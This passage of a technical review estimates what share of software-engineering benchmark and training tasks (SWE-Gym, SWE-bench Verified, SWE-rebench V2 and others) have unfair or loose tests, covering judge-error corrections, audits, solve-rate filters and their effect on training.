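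The estimate depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity here, because most tasks are sound. If the specificity is 95% instead of 85%, the true share is 26%. If it is 73%, the true share is zero, and every flag is a mistake. Lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 16% to 18%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected figure is too high when the true share is below a threshold and too low when it is above. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the threshold is 60%. An uncorrected audit of a whole dataset is therefore likely to overestimate the share of flawed tasks, but the same judge could underestimate it among never-solved tasks if most of those are flawed.

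Aggarwal and Hu measured their judges' error rates, which is unusual. On 206 tasks with known answers, the pair of judges flagged 89% of the over-strict tasks and 4% of the fine ones. Sensitivity was 97% for tasks from the original SWE-bench but only 78% for those from SWE-Bench Pro, whose longer statements make it harder to tell what a test requires beyond them. Aggarwal and Hu had no reliable set of fine tasks from Pro, so the 4% comes from SWE-bench Verified alone. The next table shows their results after the correction, under several assumptions.

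| Benchmark | Flagged | Sensitivity | Sound tasks flagged | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 89% | 4% | 22% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 97% | 4% | 21% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 35% | 89% | 4% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 35% | 78% | 4% | 42% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 35% | 78% | 15% (invented) | 32% |

The figure for Verified hardly changes, but the figure for Pro ranges from 32% to 42%, depending on error rates that nobody has measured well.

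All these corrections assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the full dataset as on the tasks used to test it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to reviews of scientific papers, calls this kind of assumption plausible but untested. It is doubtful for Aggarwal and Hu's judges, because their test set contains few borderline tasks, where a judge is most likely to go wrong. All three human annotators approved each of the fine tasks, and at least 90% of the top systems solve each one. All three annotators objected to many of the over-strict tasks. The two judges' scores were far apart on 6% of the test tasks but on 10% to 11% of the tasks in the full benchmarks, which suggests that the full benchmarks are harder to judge.

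It helps to test the judge on tasks from the dataset itself, including tasks it did not flag. Checking only flagged tasks, as OpenAI did for SWE-Bench Pro, can reveal false alarms but not missed flaws.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance that keeps the sources of error apart:

variance = [ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × S₀(1 − S₀)/m₀ + T² × S₁(1 − S₁)/m₁ ] / (S₀ + S₁ − 1)²

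Here *F* is the flagged share, *T* the corrected share, *S₁* the sensitivity and *S₀* the specificity. The judge rates *n* tasks from the dataset, and people measure its error rates on *m₁* flawed and *m₀* sound tasks. The first term in the brackets is the sampling error, and the other two come from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly.

In the 16% example, suppose the judge rates 300 tasks and people test the judge on 100 flawed and 100 sound tasks. The 95% interval then runs from about 6% to 26%.

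| Tasks the judge rates | Sound tasks used to test it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 16% ± 10 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 16% ± 8 points |
| 300 | 1,000 | 16% ± 7 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 16% ± 3 points |

Running a language model on another 9,700 tasks is cheap, but on its own it removes only about 2 points of uncertainty. Careful human verdicts on sound tasks help more. Aggarwal and Hu's published interval of 20% to 27% for SWE-bench Verified covers only sampling error. Their judges rated all 500 tasks, so the estimate for those tasks has no sampling error, but the uncertainty about the judges' error rates is still about 4 points either way.

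The correction becomes unreliable when the denominator is small. A judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity gives a denominator of 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which multiplies any error in the numerator by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have long warned against applying the correction indiscriminately. With a judge that poor, it would be better to have people audit a smaller sample.

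### Audits of failed attempts

Some auditors start from failed attempts instead of from the tasks. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this in *E2E-SWE* for a benchmark of 186 tasks in which a model builds a whole software project from a written specification. They took one attempt at every task from each of four models, 744 in all. For each failed test, a language model read the specification, the test, the error and the generated code, and decided whether the tested model or the task was at fault.

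The judge blamed the task for at least one failure in 29 attempts (3.9%). In 13 of these, the model also made other mistakes that would have failed the attempt, so ignoring the failures blamed on the task would turn 16 attempts (2.2%) into passes. Ding and colleagues caution that these are a judge's opinions, and that the judge may wrongly blame a task when a requirement follows from several distant parts of a long specification.

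The judge blamed the task in 29 of 744 attempts, or 3.9%, but this isn't the share of tasks that are flawed. Each task had four attempts, so the 29 could come from as few as eight tasks or as many as 29, which is 4% to 16% of the benchmark. The 744 attempts also include ones that passed. Judging by the four models' average scores, a little over half failed, so the judge blamed the task in about 8% of failed attempts.

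An audit like this can miss flaws. If a test requires one of two reasonable choices and all four models happen to make that choice, there is no failure to investigate. If a program crashes early, it may never reach the unfair part of a test. Weak tests don't show up either, because they produce passes.

Ding and colleagues had also used the same kind of review to find and repair defects while building the benchmark. The low rate is a good sign that the repairs worked, but both rounds could have missed defects that this kind of judge tends to overlook.

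On the other hand, failed attempts can expose flaws that are hard to spot by reading. In the work on version 2 of SWE-Bench Pro, one audit compared each task's statement with its tests and reference patch and flagged 161 tasks. A second audit examined failed attempts and flagged 54, including 39 that the first had not. The overlap was small partly because the first audit also looked for weak tests and leaked solutions, which don't cause failures.

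## How many never-solved tasks turn out to be flawed

Solve rates and audits usually cover different tasks, which makes it hard to tell how well one predicts the other. The SWE-Gym training set is an exception, because in November 2026 Zhang and colleagues published an audit of it together with the results of eight attempts per task by Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model. We can therefore count how many of the never-solved tasks are flawed. Here, a task counts as never solved if all eight attempts failed, and as sometimes solved if one to seven passed.

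### How the audit worked

SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks. Zhang and colleagues first removed duplicates, tasks with broken environments, tasks whose reference patch was known to be defective, and tasks whose statement was empty, misleading or only a link. This left 2,001 tasks for the main part of the audit.

Two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then judged whether each assertion in the tests could reject a correct fix. An assertion is a single check inside a test, for example that an error message equals a certain string. The models saw the problem statement, the test code, the relevant parts of the repository, and the reference patch, labelled as one possible solution, but not any solve rates. Requiring a specific detail, such as a naming convention, didn't count as a flaw if a solver could work it out from the repository.

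If neither model flagged any assertion as suspicious, the task passed. Otherwise, each model wrote an alternative fix, which the paper calls a witness, and ran the tests on it. A witness follows the problem statement but differs from the reference patch in the suspicious detail. A task was labeled "flawed" only if a witness failed the tests and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the statement.

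For 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, each model also reviewed the other's witness, and the two debated once. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

The final verdict for 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks (55%) was that their tests reject correct fixes. Both models upheld this verdict for 963 tasks, and only one did for the other 128. About half of the verdicts involve tests of behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth (a task can have several problems). In one task from DVC, a data management tool, a test depends on the names of a private method and a private flag, neither of which appears in the issue.

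Some of the disputed cases are difficult for people too. In a task from the medical-imaging library MONAI, the issue describes a conversion function that adds an unwanted dimension to zero-dimensional arrays. The hidden test also runs the function on the plain integer 5. One model interpreted the issue as covering only arrays. The other cited the issue's explanation of the underlying cause, which is demonstrated with an integer, as evidence that a fix must handle integers too.

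### Never-solved and sometimes-solved tasks compared

Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 tasks for their training experiments. The sample had 77 never-solved tasks and 435 sometimes-solved ones. Of the never-solved tasks, 57 (74%) were flawed, compared with 85 (20%) of the sometimes-solved ones.

These figures leave out flawed tasks that the researchers repaired. They tried to repair 588 tasks, nearly always by adding the missing requirement to the statement, and succeeded with 184. Those 184 were still flawed when SWE-Gym was published, so it is better to include them when estimating how many tasks were flawed at that time. Including them raises the shares to 83% and 28%.

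| Flawed tasks counted | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired tasks only (main figures) | 74% | 20% |
| Repaired tasks included | 83% | 28% |
| Only verdicts that both models upheld | 68% | 13% |
| Main count, tasks with one test to fix | 62% | 12% |
| Main count, tasks with two or three tests to fix | 78% | 24% |
| Main count, tasks with four or more tests to fix | 83% | 32% |

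The contrast remains large in each of the last three rows, which compare tasks with similar numbers of tests. The number of tests therefore doesn't fully explain the contrast, although a task with many tests is harder to pass and has more assertions that could be unfair.

The researchers also had the model make 16 more attempts, with a larger budget, at each never-solved task in the pool they had sampled from. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those that the model now solved at least once. We would expect this difference from the earlier calculations. Even so, about one in five of the tasks that the model had failed 24 times had no flaw, or only a repairable one.

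### How reliable the verdicts are

Running a witness proves that the tests reject it, but whether it is a correct fix is still a model's judgment, often only that of the model that wrote it. If models tend to call the tests flawed when a task is confusing, they would report more flaws among difficult tasks even if those tasks were no more likely to be flawed.

The witnesses seem to be competent work. Almost all (98.3%) passed every test of existing behaviour, and 92.1% also passed every new test without a suspicious assertion. So most witnesses failed only because of the suspicious detail.

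Two authors also checked some of the audit's verdicts without AI help and without knowing what the audit had concluded. They judged whether the task statement or the repository specifies what each assertion checks, for 45 assertions that the audit had flagged and 30 that it hadn't. Both judged that 33 of the 45 flagged assertions depend on something left unspecified.

All eight flagged assertions from never-solved tasks held up, but only 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved tasks did (68%). False alarms therefore seem more common among tasks the model can solve. If the judges were mistaking difficulty for unfairness, we would expect more false alarms among the never-solved tasks. Applying the 68% to the sometimes-solved tasks would reduce their flawed share from 20% to about 13%, the same as the figure for verdicts that both models upheld. Eight is a small sample, though. If only 70% of the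 verdicts on never-solved tasks were right, all eight would still hold up about 6% of the time.

Missed flaws seem to be rare. One author thought that 3 of the 30 unflagged assertions depended on something the task left open, and the other thought only one did. The researchers also put 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks through the full procedure, with witnesses and debate, and found two that were flawed, though only one model judged one of these to be flawed.

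In separate, earlier work, Wang, Xu and He (2026, *PAIChecker*) checked the same dataset for a related problem, mismatches between an issue and the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, usually containing both a fix and tests. Two annotators independently labelled all 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym and found mismatches in 44.3%. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

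Not all of these mismatches make the tests unfair. For example, Wang and colleagues count a pull request that completes an earlier, partial fix, although its tests may be perfectly fair. Three of their categories are more relevant:

- The pull request does more than the issue asks (17.6% of tasks).
- The tests require exact text that the issue doesn't give (15.9%).
- Important details appear only in the later discussion, or the discussion changes the request (14.0%).

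In the pool from which Zhang and colleagues drew their sample, the annotators had put 61% of the never-solved tasks in at least one of these three categories, compared with 21% of the sometimes-solved tasks. This difference therefore doesn't depend on using language models as judges.

However, the two sets of labels often disagree about individual tasks. The audit found flaws in 82% of the tasks in the three categories, but also in 37% of the others. The labels agree on about 70% of the tasks, compared with about 49% expected by chance. Two other sets of labels agree even less. SPICE, an automated labeller that applies the criteria of SWE-bench Verified, flagged 143 of 644 tasks in SWE-Gym, while Wang and colleagues report 281 mismatches in the same tasks in *PAIChecker*. Only 78 tasks are on both lists, compared with about 62 expected if the flags were independent. Much of the disagreement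 arises because the labellers look for different problems. For example, one task is only on the *PAIChecker* list because its reference patch introduces a new bug, which has little to do with whether the task statement is clear.

The repairs provide a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues measured 154 tasks before and after repair, and the number of passes out of eight rose by an average of 2.1. The average didn't change on 92 unaltered tasks that they also measured twice. The added sentences shouldn't have helped much if the programming had been the real obstacle.

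Some of the added sentences do make the programming easier as well. In another DVC task, the tests call a particular function directly, so the repair had to name that function, and this also told the model where the fix belongs. The task went from no passes to seven out of eight, but we can't tell how much of this came from making the test fair and how much from the hint. (Two models had checked every repair for leaked solutions.)

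Training results also support the verdicts. As the model improved, it succeeded in 7.6% of attempts at the never-solved tasks that the audit didn't flag, but in only 0.8% of attempts at the flawed ones. The judges hadn't seen any solve rates, so they couldn't have used them to pick out the tasks that would stay unsolved.

### Stronger solvers and other datasets

The 74% depends on the solver. A stronger model would solve many of the sound tasks in the never-solved group, so the flawed share of the remainder should rise, unless the model also passes many flawed tasks by guessing or remembering the original fix.

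Wang and colleagues have data on SWE-bench Verified from a much larger panel of 131 agents. The panel left 34 of the 500 tasks unsolved, and 14 of these (41%) have a mismatch between issue and pull request. Of the tasks that more than 100 agents solved, only 5.7% have such a mismatch. The 41% figure is lower than those for SWE-Gym even though the panel was stronger, probably because people had already screened this benchmark for vague statements and unfair tests. Only one of its 500 tasks requires exact text that the issue doesn't give, compared with nearly one in six in SWE-Gym.

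These mismatches are an imperfect guide to unfair tests. The most common mismatch in SWE-bench Verified is a pull request that introduced a bug or left the problem partly unsolved. A correct fix could still pass the tests for such a task. OpenAI's engineers, who looked specifically for tests that reject good solutions, found more flawed tasks in the same benchmark.

*The Verification Horizon* describes the same pattern in SWE-ReBench, another collection of repository tasks. The Qwen team had an early version of one of its models attempt each task several times and used an automated judge to rate the tasks' quality. Low-quality tasks made up a much larger share of those the model never solved, while most tasks with high solve rates were high-quality. The team concludes that low solve rates partly reflect bad tasks.

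The judge is an agent that can explore the repository and run commands to check whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The team compared its verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100% when the judge matches every label. Depending on the setup, the judge scored 91% to 95% on clarity but only 75% to 81% on whether the tests match the instructions, which matters more for finding over-strict tests.

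Random errors by the judge would make the difference between solved and unsolved tasks look smaller than it is. Errors that depend on difficulty could exaggerate it, and the Qwen team didn't guard against this by running alternative fixes. Its result is a useful second example of the pattern, but the SWE-Gym audit is better evidence of how large the difference is.

### The flawed share of the whole pool

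The 512-task sample isn't representative of SWE-Gym, because Zhang and colleagues limited never-solved tasks to 15% of it. The pool behind the sample contains 1,413 tasks, and 54% of them are never solved. It excludes tasks that the model always solves and tasks whose statement another model rated as underspecified. In this pool, 71.3% of the never-solved tasks and 18.2% of the sometimes-solved ones are flawed, leaving out the repaired tasks. The overall share is therefore

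0.54 × 71.3% + 0.46 × 18.2% ≈ 47%

For every 1,000 tasks in the pool, the numbers are roughly these:

| | Flawed | Not counted as flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 385 | 155 | 540 |
| Sometimes solved | 84 | 376 | 460 |
| Total | 469 | 531 | 1,000 |

Without an audit, someone might assume that every never-solved task is flawed and every other task is sound. This puts the flawed share at 54%, close to the actual 47%, but only because two errors partly cancel. Out of every 1,000 tasks, the assumption mislabels 155 sound tasks as flawed and 84 flawed tasks as sound, so it gets about a quarter of the tasks wrong.

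They don't cancel as well in other sets. The next table applies the same shortcut to the 512-task sample and to SWE-bench Verified.

| Set | Estimate from never-solved tasks | Share the auditors found | Wrongly condemned | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym pool, one small model | 54% | 47% | 15% | 8% |
| SWE-Gym 512-task sample, same model | 15% | 28% | 4% | 17% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 131 agents | 7% | 14% | 4% | 11% |

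(The last row uses the mismatches from Wang and colleagues, so its "flawed" tasks aren't quite the same kind as the others.)

In the 512-task sample, the shortcut's estimate is only about half the true share, although the tasks come from the same pool and the same model attempted them. The only important difference is the proportion of never-solved tasks. A weak solver leaves many sound tasks unsolved, which raises the estimate. With a stronger solver or more attempts, fewer sound tasks go unsolved, and the flawed tasks that sometimes pass matter more.

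This happened in the pool itself with the 16 extra attempts. If all the never-solved tasks received them, the percentages given earlier imply that the model solved about 18% of those tasks. The shortcut would then give about 44%, which is slightly too low, instead of 54%, which is too high.

Including the repaired tasks also changes the direction of the error. The pool doesn't have its own figures for this, but if the sample's 83% and 28% apply, about 58% of the pool was flawed in its original form. An estimate of 54% is then too low. (None of these numbers should be confused with the 55% from the full audit, which also covers tasks that the model always solves.)

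### From flawed to unsolvable

A flawed task may still be solvable. In the pool, the model solved 84 of every 469 flawed tasks (18%) at least once in eight attempts. The full audit also found flaws in some tasks that the model solved every time.

We can estimate the unsolvable share more closely by counting only the flawed tasks that stayed unsolved through all 24 attempts. They make up about 35% of the pool, or somewhat more if we include the repaired tasks. This estimate could still be too high, because a stronger model might reliably make the choices that some of these tests require, or too low, because it leaves out unsolvable tasks that the model passed by luck.

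The audit's criterion is stricter than the basic definition of a flawed task, which makes the first error less likely. The judges were supposed to object only if passing requires information that neither the statement nor the repository provides. If they applied this rule correctly, the solver of a flagged task has to guess. But some guesses are much easier than others, and the verdicts don't measure how likely the solver is to guess right. For 471 tasks in the full audit, the researchers or their models concluded that no change to the statement could repair the problem, often because the test depends on a private name or an internal module. These tasks are among the least likely to be solved by a natural guess.

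### What a solve-rate filter removes

Many developers drop never-solved tasks before training. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, attempt each programming-contest problem eight times and excluded those it never solved. After this and several other filters, 8,520 problems remained. The team applied a similar rule to mathematics questions because people who looked at the ones DeepSeek-R1 consistently failed often found them ambiguous or garbled. They don't report a similar inspection of the code problems.

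The filter probably removed little useful training data, because the models they were training had only 7 and 14 billion parameters. If DeepSeek-R1 fails a problem eight times, a weaker model will rarely pass it and so would learn little from it. But repeated failure by a small model doesn't prove that a problem is unsolvable. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 53 benchmark problems that it had previously failed 64 times in a row.

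In the SWE-Gym pool, dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 82% of the flawed tasks and 29% of the tasks not counted as flawed, which would lower the flawed share from 47% to 18%. This isn't bad for a quick cleanup. In the 512-task sample, which has far fewer never-solved tasks, the same filter would remove only 40% of the flawed tasks.

But removing flawed tasks matters only if they affect training. Zhang and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on the 512 tasks three times, with different random seeds. This produced 3,840 groups of eight attempts. The model could learn from 2,365 of these groups because they contained both passes and failures.

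| Flawed tasks in the sample | Share of all tasks | Share of groups with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved before training | 16.6% | 19.5% |

Flawed tasks that are never solved waste computation but otherwise have almost no effect. Those that are sometimes solved supply about a fifth of the training signal, and a filter based on solve rate keeps all of them. The filter would remove only 4% of the mixed groups that come from flawed tasks.

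Many of the failed attempts at a flawed task may really be wrong, so a group from such a task isn't necessarily misleading. To check this, the researchers disabled the unfair assertions and reran the tests on attempts that had received no reward. They could do this properly for 20 of the 85 flawed tasks that were sometimes solved. About 30% of the failed attempts now passed, and 26 of the 49 mixed groups contained at least one of them. If the other tasks are similar, about a tenth of all the groups that the model learned from contained at least one attempt that got no reward only because of an unfair assertion.

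Chen and colleagues also tested how unfair tests affect training on contest problems. When they added problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose reference solution failed, the model stopped improving at a lower level than it had without them. They suggest that the model learned to avoid correct algorithms because the tests had rejected them. This could happen only on problems where some attempts passed, since in their setup a problem has no effect on the model when all eight attempts fail. A filter that looks for problems with no passes would therefore miss the problems that cause this harm.

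### Training on filtered and audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared three training sets of 512 tasks each. The original set is the sample described above. For the filtered set, they replaced the original set's 77 never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones from the same pool. For the audited set, they used only tasks that had passed the audit or been repaired, and matched the original set's mix of solve rates. The original and audited sets have 314 tasks in common.

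They trained the model three times on each set and tested it on two benchmarks that share no repositories with the training tasks. The figures are averages over the three runs.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 (638 tasks) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
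| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |

As intended, the filter reduced the share of groups in which all eight attempts fail from 20.7% to 8.3%, so training wasted less computation. However, 19.9% of the groups with mixed results still came from flawed tasks, and the average score on the two benchmarks was no better than with the original set.

Three runs per set isn't many. Averaged over both benchmarks, the runs on the audited set gained 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points, and those on the original set gained 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5. Every audited-set run gained more than every original-set run, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the two sets were equally good. On each benchmark separately, the two sets' ranges of gains overlap.

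The result for the filtered set is less certain because one of its runs ended 5.7 points below the starting model on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Without that run, the average gain would be 2.3 points, which is better than the original set's 1.4 but still well below the audited set's 3.9. So the experiment shows that filtering probably isn't as good as an audit, but not that it is harmful or useless.

It is also unclear why the audited set did better. Only 42 of its tasks have repaired statements, so most of the difference must come from replacing flawed tasks with sound ones. The model may have benefited from fewer misleading rewards, or from hard tasks that it could eventually solve. Never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the mixed groups in the audited set and only 2.6% in the original one, and the filtered set had no such tasks. Zhang and colleagues say their runs can't separate the two explanations,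 and they tested only one model on one source of tasks.

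## Why published figures for training sets differ

The 55% figure is for SWE-Gym alone, and published figures for other training sets range from about 7% to 86%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and which tasks they examined, so the figures can't all be compared as shares of unsolvable tasks.

### A judge's verdicts on 17,861 tasks

The execution check that Liu and colleagues ran on R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE left 17,861 tasks. They then gave each one to a judge, an agent running on the language model Qwen3.8-27B. The judge had the issue, the tests and the gold patch, and it could run code in the task's environment. It answered three questions in this order:

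1. Does the gold patch fix the issue?
2. Do the tests check what the issue asks for?
3. Does the issue state what the tests demand?

A task was removed if the answer to either of the first two questions was "no". If only the third answer was "no", the judge added the missing requirement to the issue and the task stayed.

The judge answered the second question by writing its own patches and running the tests on them. Some patches were plausible but wrong, such as a shortcut that only hides the reported symptom, and the tests were too loose if one of these passed. Others were correct but different from the gold patch. If one of these failed, the judge labeled the tests "over-restrictive", which corresponds to "over-strict".

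In a task from the image library Pillow, the reported issue is that inverting a black-and-white image raises an error. The test calls the function but doesn't check the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged gets full reward. In a task from walinuxagent, an Azure tool, the reported issue is that the help text leaves out an option. The judge added the option to the printed text, which is all the issue required, but the patch failed because the function must also return the text to pass the test.

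| Verdict | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged | 3,515 | 5,308 | 9,038 | 17,861 |
| Tests too loose | 28.1% | 21.8% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Tests over-restrictive | 8.0% | 23.1% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Tests off target | 0.8% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Gold patch doesn't fully fix the issue | 2.7% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| Kept with a rewritten issue | 9.4% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 6.9% |
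| Kept unchanged | 50.0% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 35.1% |

(The remaining 0.3% are judge errors and failed rewrites.)

The judge rejected 9,379 tasks, or 52.5%, because the tests and the issue disagree. More than half of these have tests that are too loose, which doesn't make a task unsolvable. The verdicts that bear on solvability are these:

- 3,143 tasks have over-restrictive tests.
- 885 have off-target tests. These presumably check something other than what the issue asks for, so a solver who does only what it asks will usually fail.
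- 1,233 had an issue that left out something the tests demand, until the judge rewrote it.

Together they account for 5,261 tasks, or 29.5% of those judged. The share is 18% for R2E-Gym, 44% for SWE-rebench V2 and 25% for Scale-SWE. These are the shares of tasks that are flawed, and some flawed tasks are still solvable.

The count is slightly low because the questions stop at the first "no". The judge found a missing requirement in 2,027 tasks, including the 1,233 with rewritten issues, but it had already rejected most of the others for another reason. Some of those are counted anyway because their tests are over-restrictive or off target. Adding the rest raises the share to about 31%.

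There could also be false alarms. A single, fairly small model judged whether each alternative patch was correct, and it wrote the records of its test runs itself. Liu and colleagues did train a model on the 7,500 tasks that the judge kept and, separately, on 7,500 that it had mostly rejected. After 250 steps, the model passed all eight attempts in a group on 35.3% of the kept tasks, compared with 23.8% of the other set. Loose tests make tasks easier to pass, so the lower figure probably reflects tasks whose tests reject good patches. This evidence is indirect, though, and most of the paper's comparisons use one run per set.

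The same appendix breaks down the execution check in more detail. Of the 2,345 tasks that failed validation, 1,652 failed because the gold patch didn't make the declared tests pass, and another 126 failed because the patch didn't apply. Most of the failures therefore involved the gold patch, so the earlier 4.2% ceiling on unsatisfiable tests is too low. The safe ceiling is the full 15.3% that the check rejected, though the true share is probably much lower, for the reason given earlier.

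### Labels in SWE-rebench V2

In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) describe building one of these three datasets, which has 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. They started with 41,349 tasks in which the fix made at least one failing test pass. Three language models then rated how clear each issue was, and the team removed every task that any model objected to, a total of 8,300, or 20%. They removed another 970 because their test results changed between runs.

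Many vague issues probably went undetected. Badertdinov and colleagues tested their rating prompt on the 1,699 tasks from OpenAI's 2024 screening. It caught only 10% of the issues that annotators had labelled vague, although 83% of the issues it flagged were flagged correctly. The labels were strict, since one annotator out of three was enough to mark an issue as vague. Using three models should also catch more than this test suggests. Still, Badertdinov and colleagues chose the prompt for its precision and accepted that it would miss many vague issues.

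The remaining tasks were labeled rather than deleted. A language model reads each task's issue, tests and gold patch, then labels the task A if it is clean or gives it one of seven B labels if it has a problem.

| Label | Problem | Can it make a task unsolvable? |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | A correct fix may fail unrelated tests | Sometimes |
| B2 | Tests expect names or signatures missing from the issue | Yes |
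| B3 | Essential information is behind a link | Yes, if the solver can't open it |
| B4 | The issue doesn't say what should happen | Yes |
| B5 | Tests may need unrelated changes from the gold patch | Yes |
| B6 | The task needs knowledge found in neither the issue nor the repository | Depends on what the solver knows |
| B7 | The gold patch contains test code | Not by itself |

The total number of B labels would therefore not equal the number of unsolvable tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that in tasks labelled B1, the test often fails because of a real mistake elsewhere in the code. Some tasks labelled B2 become solvable if a developer adds the names and signatures that the tests use, which the dataset supplies, to the problem statement. Two laboratories using the same dataset could then have different shares of unsolvable tasks.

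To check the labels, the team compared clean and labelled tasks with similar languages and patch sizes. Published results for both groups are available for five models. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Clean tasks | Labelled tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 8.0% |
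| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 6.0% |

The paper mentions a sample of 60 tasks, but every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 tasks per group. If so, Gemini solved 17 of the 50 clean tasks and 2 of the 50 labelled ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The labels clearly predict failure, but the models also fail most of the clean tasks, so failure is a much weaker predictor of the labels. If 30% of a dataset (an invented figure) had B labels, only 38% of the tasks that Gemini left unsolved would have them.

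Badertdinov and colleagues don't report what share of the dataset has B labels. The share can't be worked out from the same models' results on 300 randomly chosen tasks, because the matched groups of clean and labelled tasks evidently don't represent the whole dataset. Gemini solved 27.7% of the random tasks, which would fit a mixture of 79% clean tasks and 21% labelled ones. But Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32.7%, more than its rate in either group, so no mixture of the two can produce its result.

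### The figures side by side

The last column of the next table shows which of the three nested shares (unsatisfiable, unsolvable and flawed) each figure relates to. "Loosely" means that the figure includes many tasks without the defect or leaves out many that have it.

| Dataset | Counted | Figure | Out of | Method | Already filtered? | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Contest sets* | | | | | | |
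| APPS | Wrong programs among those that pass | 60% | Passing programs | Figure cited by He and colleagues | Not stated | None |
| TACO | Correct programs that fail | 19% | Correct human programs, 800 problems | Running the tests | As published | Flawed, loosely |
| CodeContests | Correct programs that fail | 14% | Same programs | Running the tests | As published | Flawed, loosely |
| HardTests | Correct programs that fail | 7% | Same programs | Running the tests | Yes, by agreement between references | Flawed, loosely |
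| HardTests | Problems with only wrong references | 6.6% | About 32,500 problems | Reference check | Yes, for missing references | None directly |
| X-Coder | Tasks on which GPT-5 passed no tests | 36.9% | Tasks before this filter | Strong solver | No | Unsolvable, loosely |
| X-Coder | Tasks with wrong expected outputs | 12.7% | 150 sampled tasks | Human audit | Probably, by the GPT-5 filter | Flawed |
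| *Repository sets* | | | | | | |
| SWE-Gym | Tests reject a correct fix | 55% | 2,001 tasks | Two model judges and test runs | Yes, for unusable tasks | Flawed |
| SWE-Gym | Tests reject a correct fix | 54% | 1,875 of those tasks | Same | Same | Flawed |
| SWE-Gym | Tests or patch go beyond the issue | 39% | Same 1,875 tasks | Human labels | Same | Flawed, loosely |
| SWE-Gym | Never solved in eight attempts | 54% | 1,413 tasks | Small model | Yes, also without always-solved tasks | Unsolvable, loosely |
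| R2E-Gym | Attempts in groups that all failed | 35% | Attempts early in training | Small model | As published | Unsolvable, loosely |
| R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE | Failed the execution check | 15.3% | 21,099 tasks | Running the tests | As published | Unsatisfiable, as a ceiling |
| Same three | Tests too loose | 30.0% | 17,861 tasks | Model judge and test runs | Yes, by the execution check | None |
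| Same three | Tests can reject a correct fix | 29.5% | 17,861 tasks | Same | Same | Flawed |
| Same three | Kept after the judge rewrote the issue | 6.9% | 17,861 tasks | Same | Same | Flawed |
| Same three | Kept after the judge rewrote the issue | 16.4% | 7,500 kept tasks | Same | Yes, by the judge too | Flawed |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Issue unclear | 20% | 41,349 tasks | Three model judges | Only for working tests | Flawed, loosely |
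| SWE-rebench V2 | Tests can reject a correct fix | 44% | 5,308 tasks | Model judge and test runs | Yes, for clarity and by the execution check | Flawed |
| Scale-SWE | Tests can reject a correct fix | 25% | 9,038 tasks | Same | Yes, by model judges and the execution check | Flawed |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Unsolved in three attempts | 67% to 86% | 300 tasks | Seven models, separately | Yes, for clarity | Unsolvable, loosely |

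### Where the differences come from

Two figures for the same dataset can be nearly equal but count opposite defects. In the three sets that Liu and colleagues judged, 30.0% of tasks have tests that are too loose and 29.5% have tests that can reject a correct fix. Combining these defects into one figure can hide large differences between datasets. The judge rejected 57% of the SWE-rebench V2 tasks and 56% of the Scale-SWE tasks over their tests. But the figures for tests that can reject a correct fix, including those where a rewritten issue solved the problem, are 44% and 25%. A developer worried about unsolvable tasks should clearly prefer Scale-SWE, while one worried about rewarding wrong patches should prefer SWE-rebench V2.

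The choice of denominator can more than double the percentage calculated from the same count. The 1,233 tasks with rewritten issues are 5.8% of the 21,099 tasks that entered the execution check, 6.9% of those the judge examined, and 16.4% of those it kept. All three percentages are correct, but only 5.8% describes the datasets as published.

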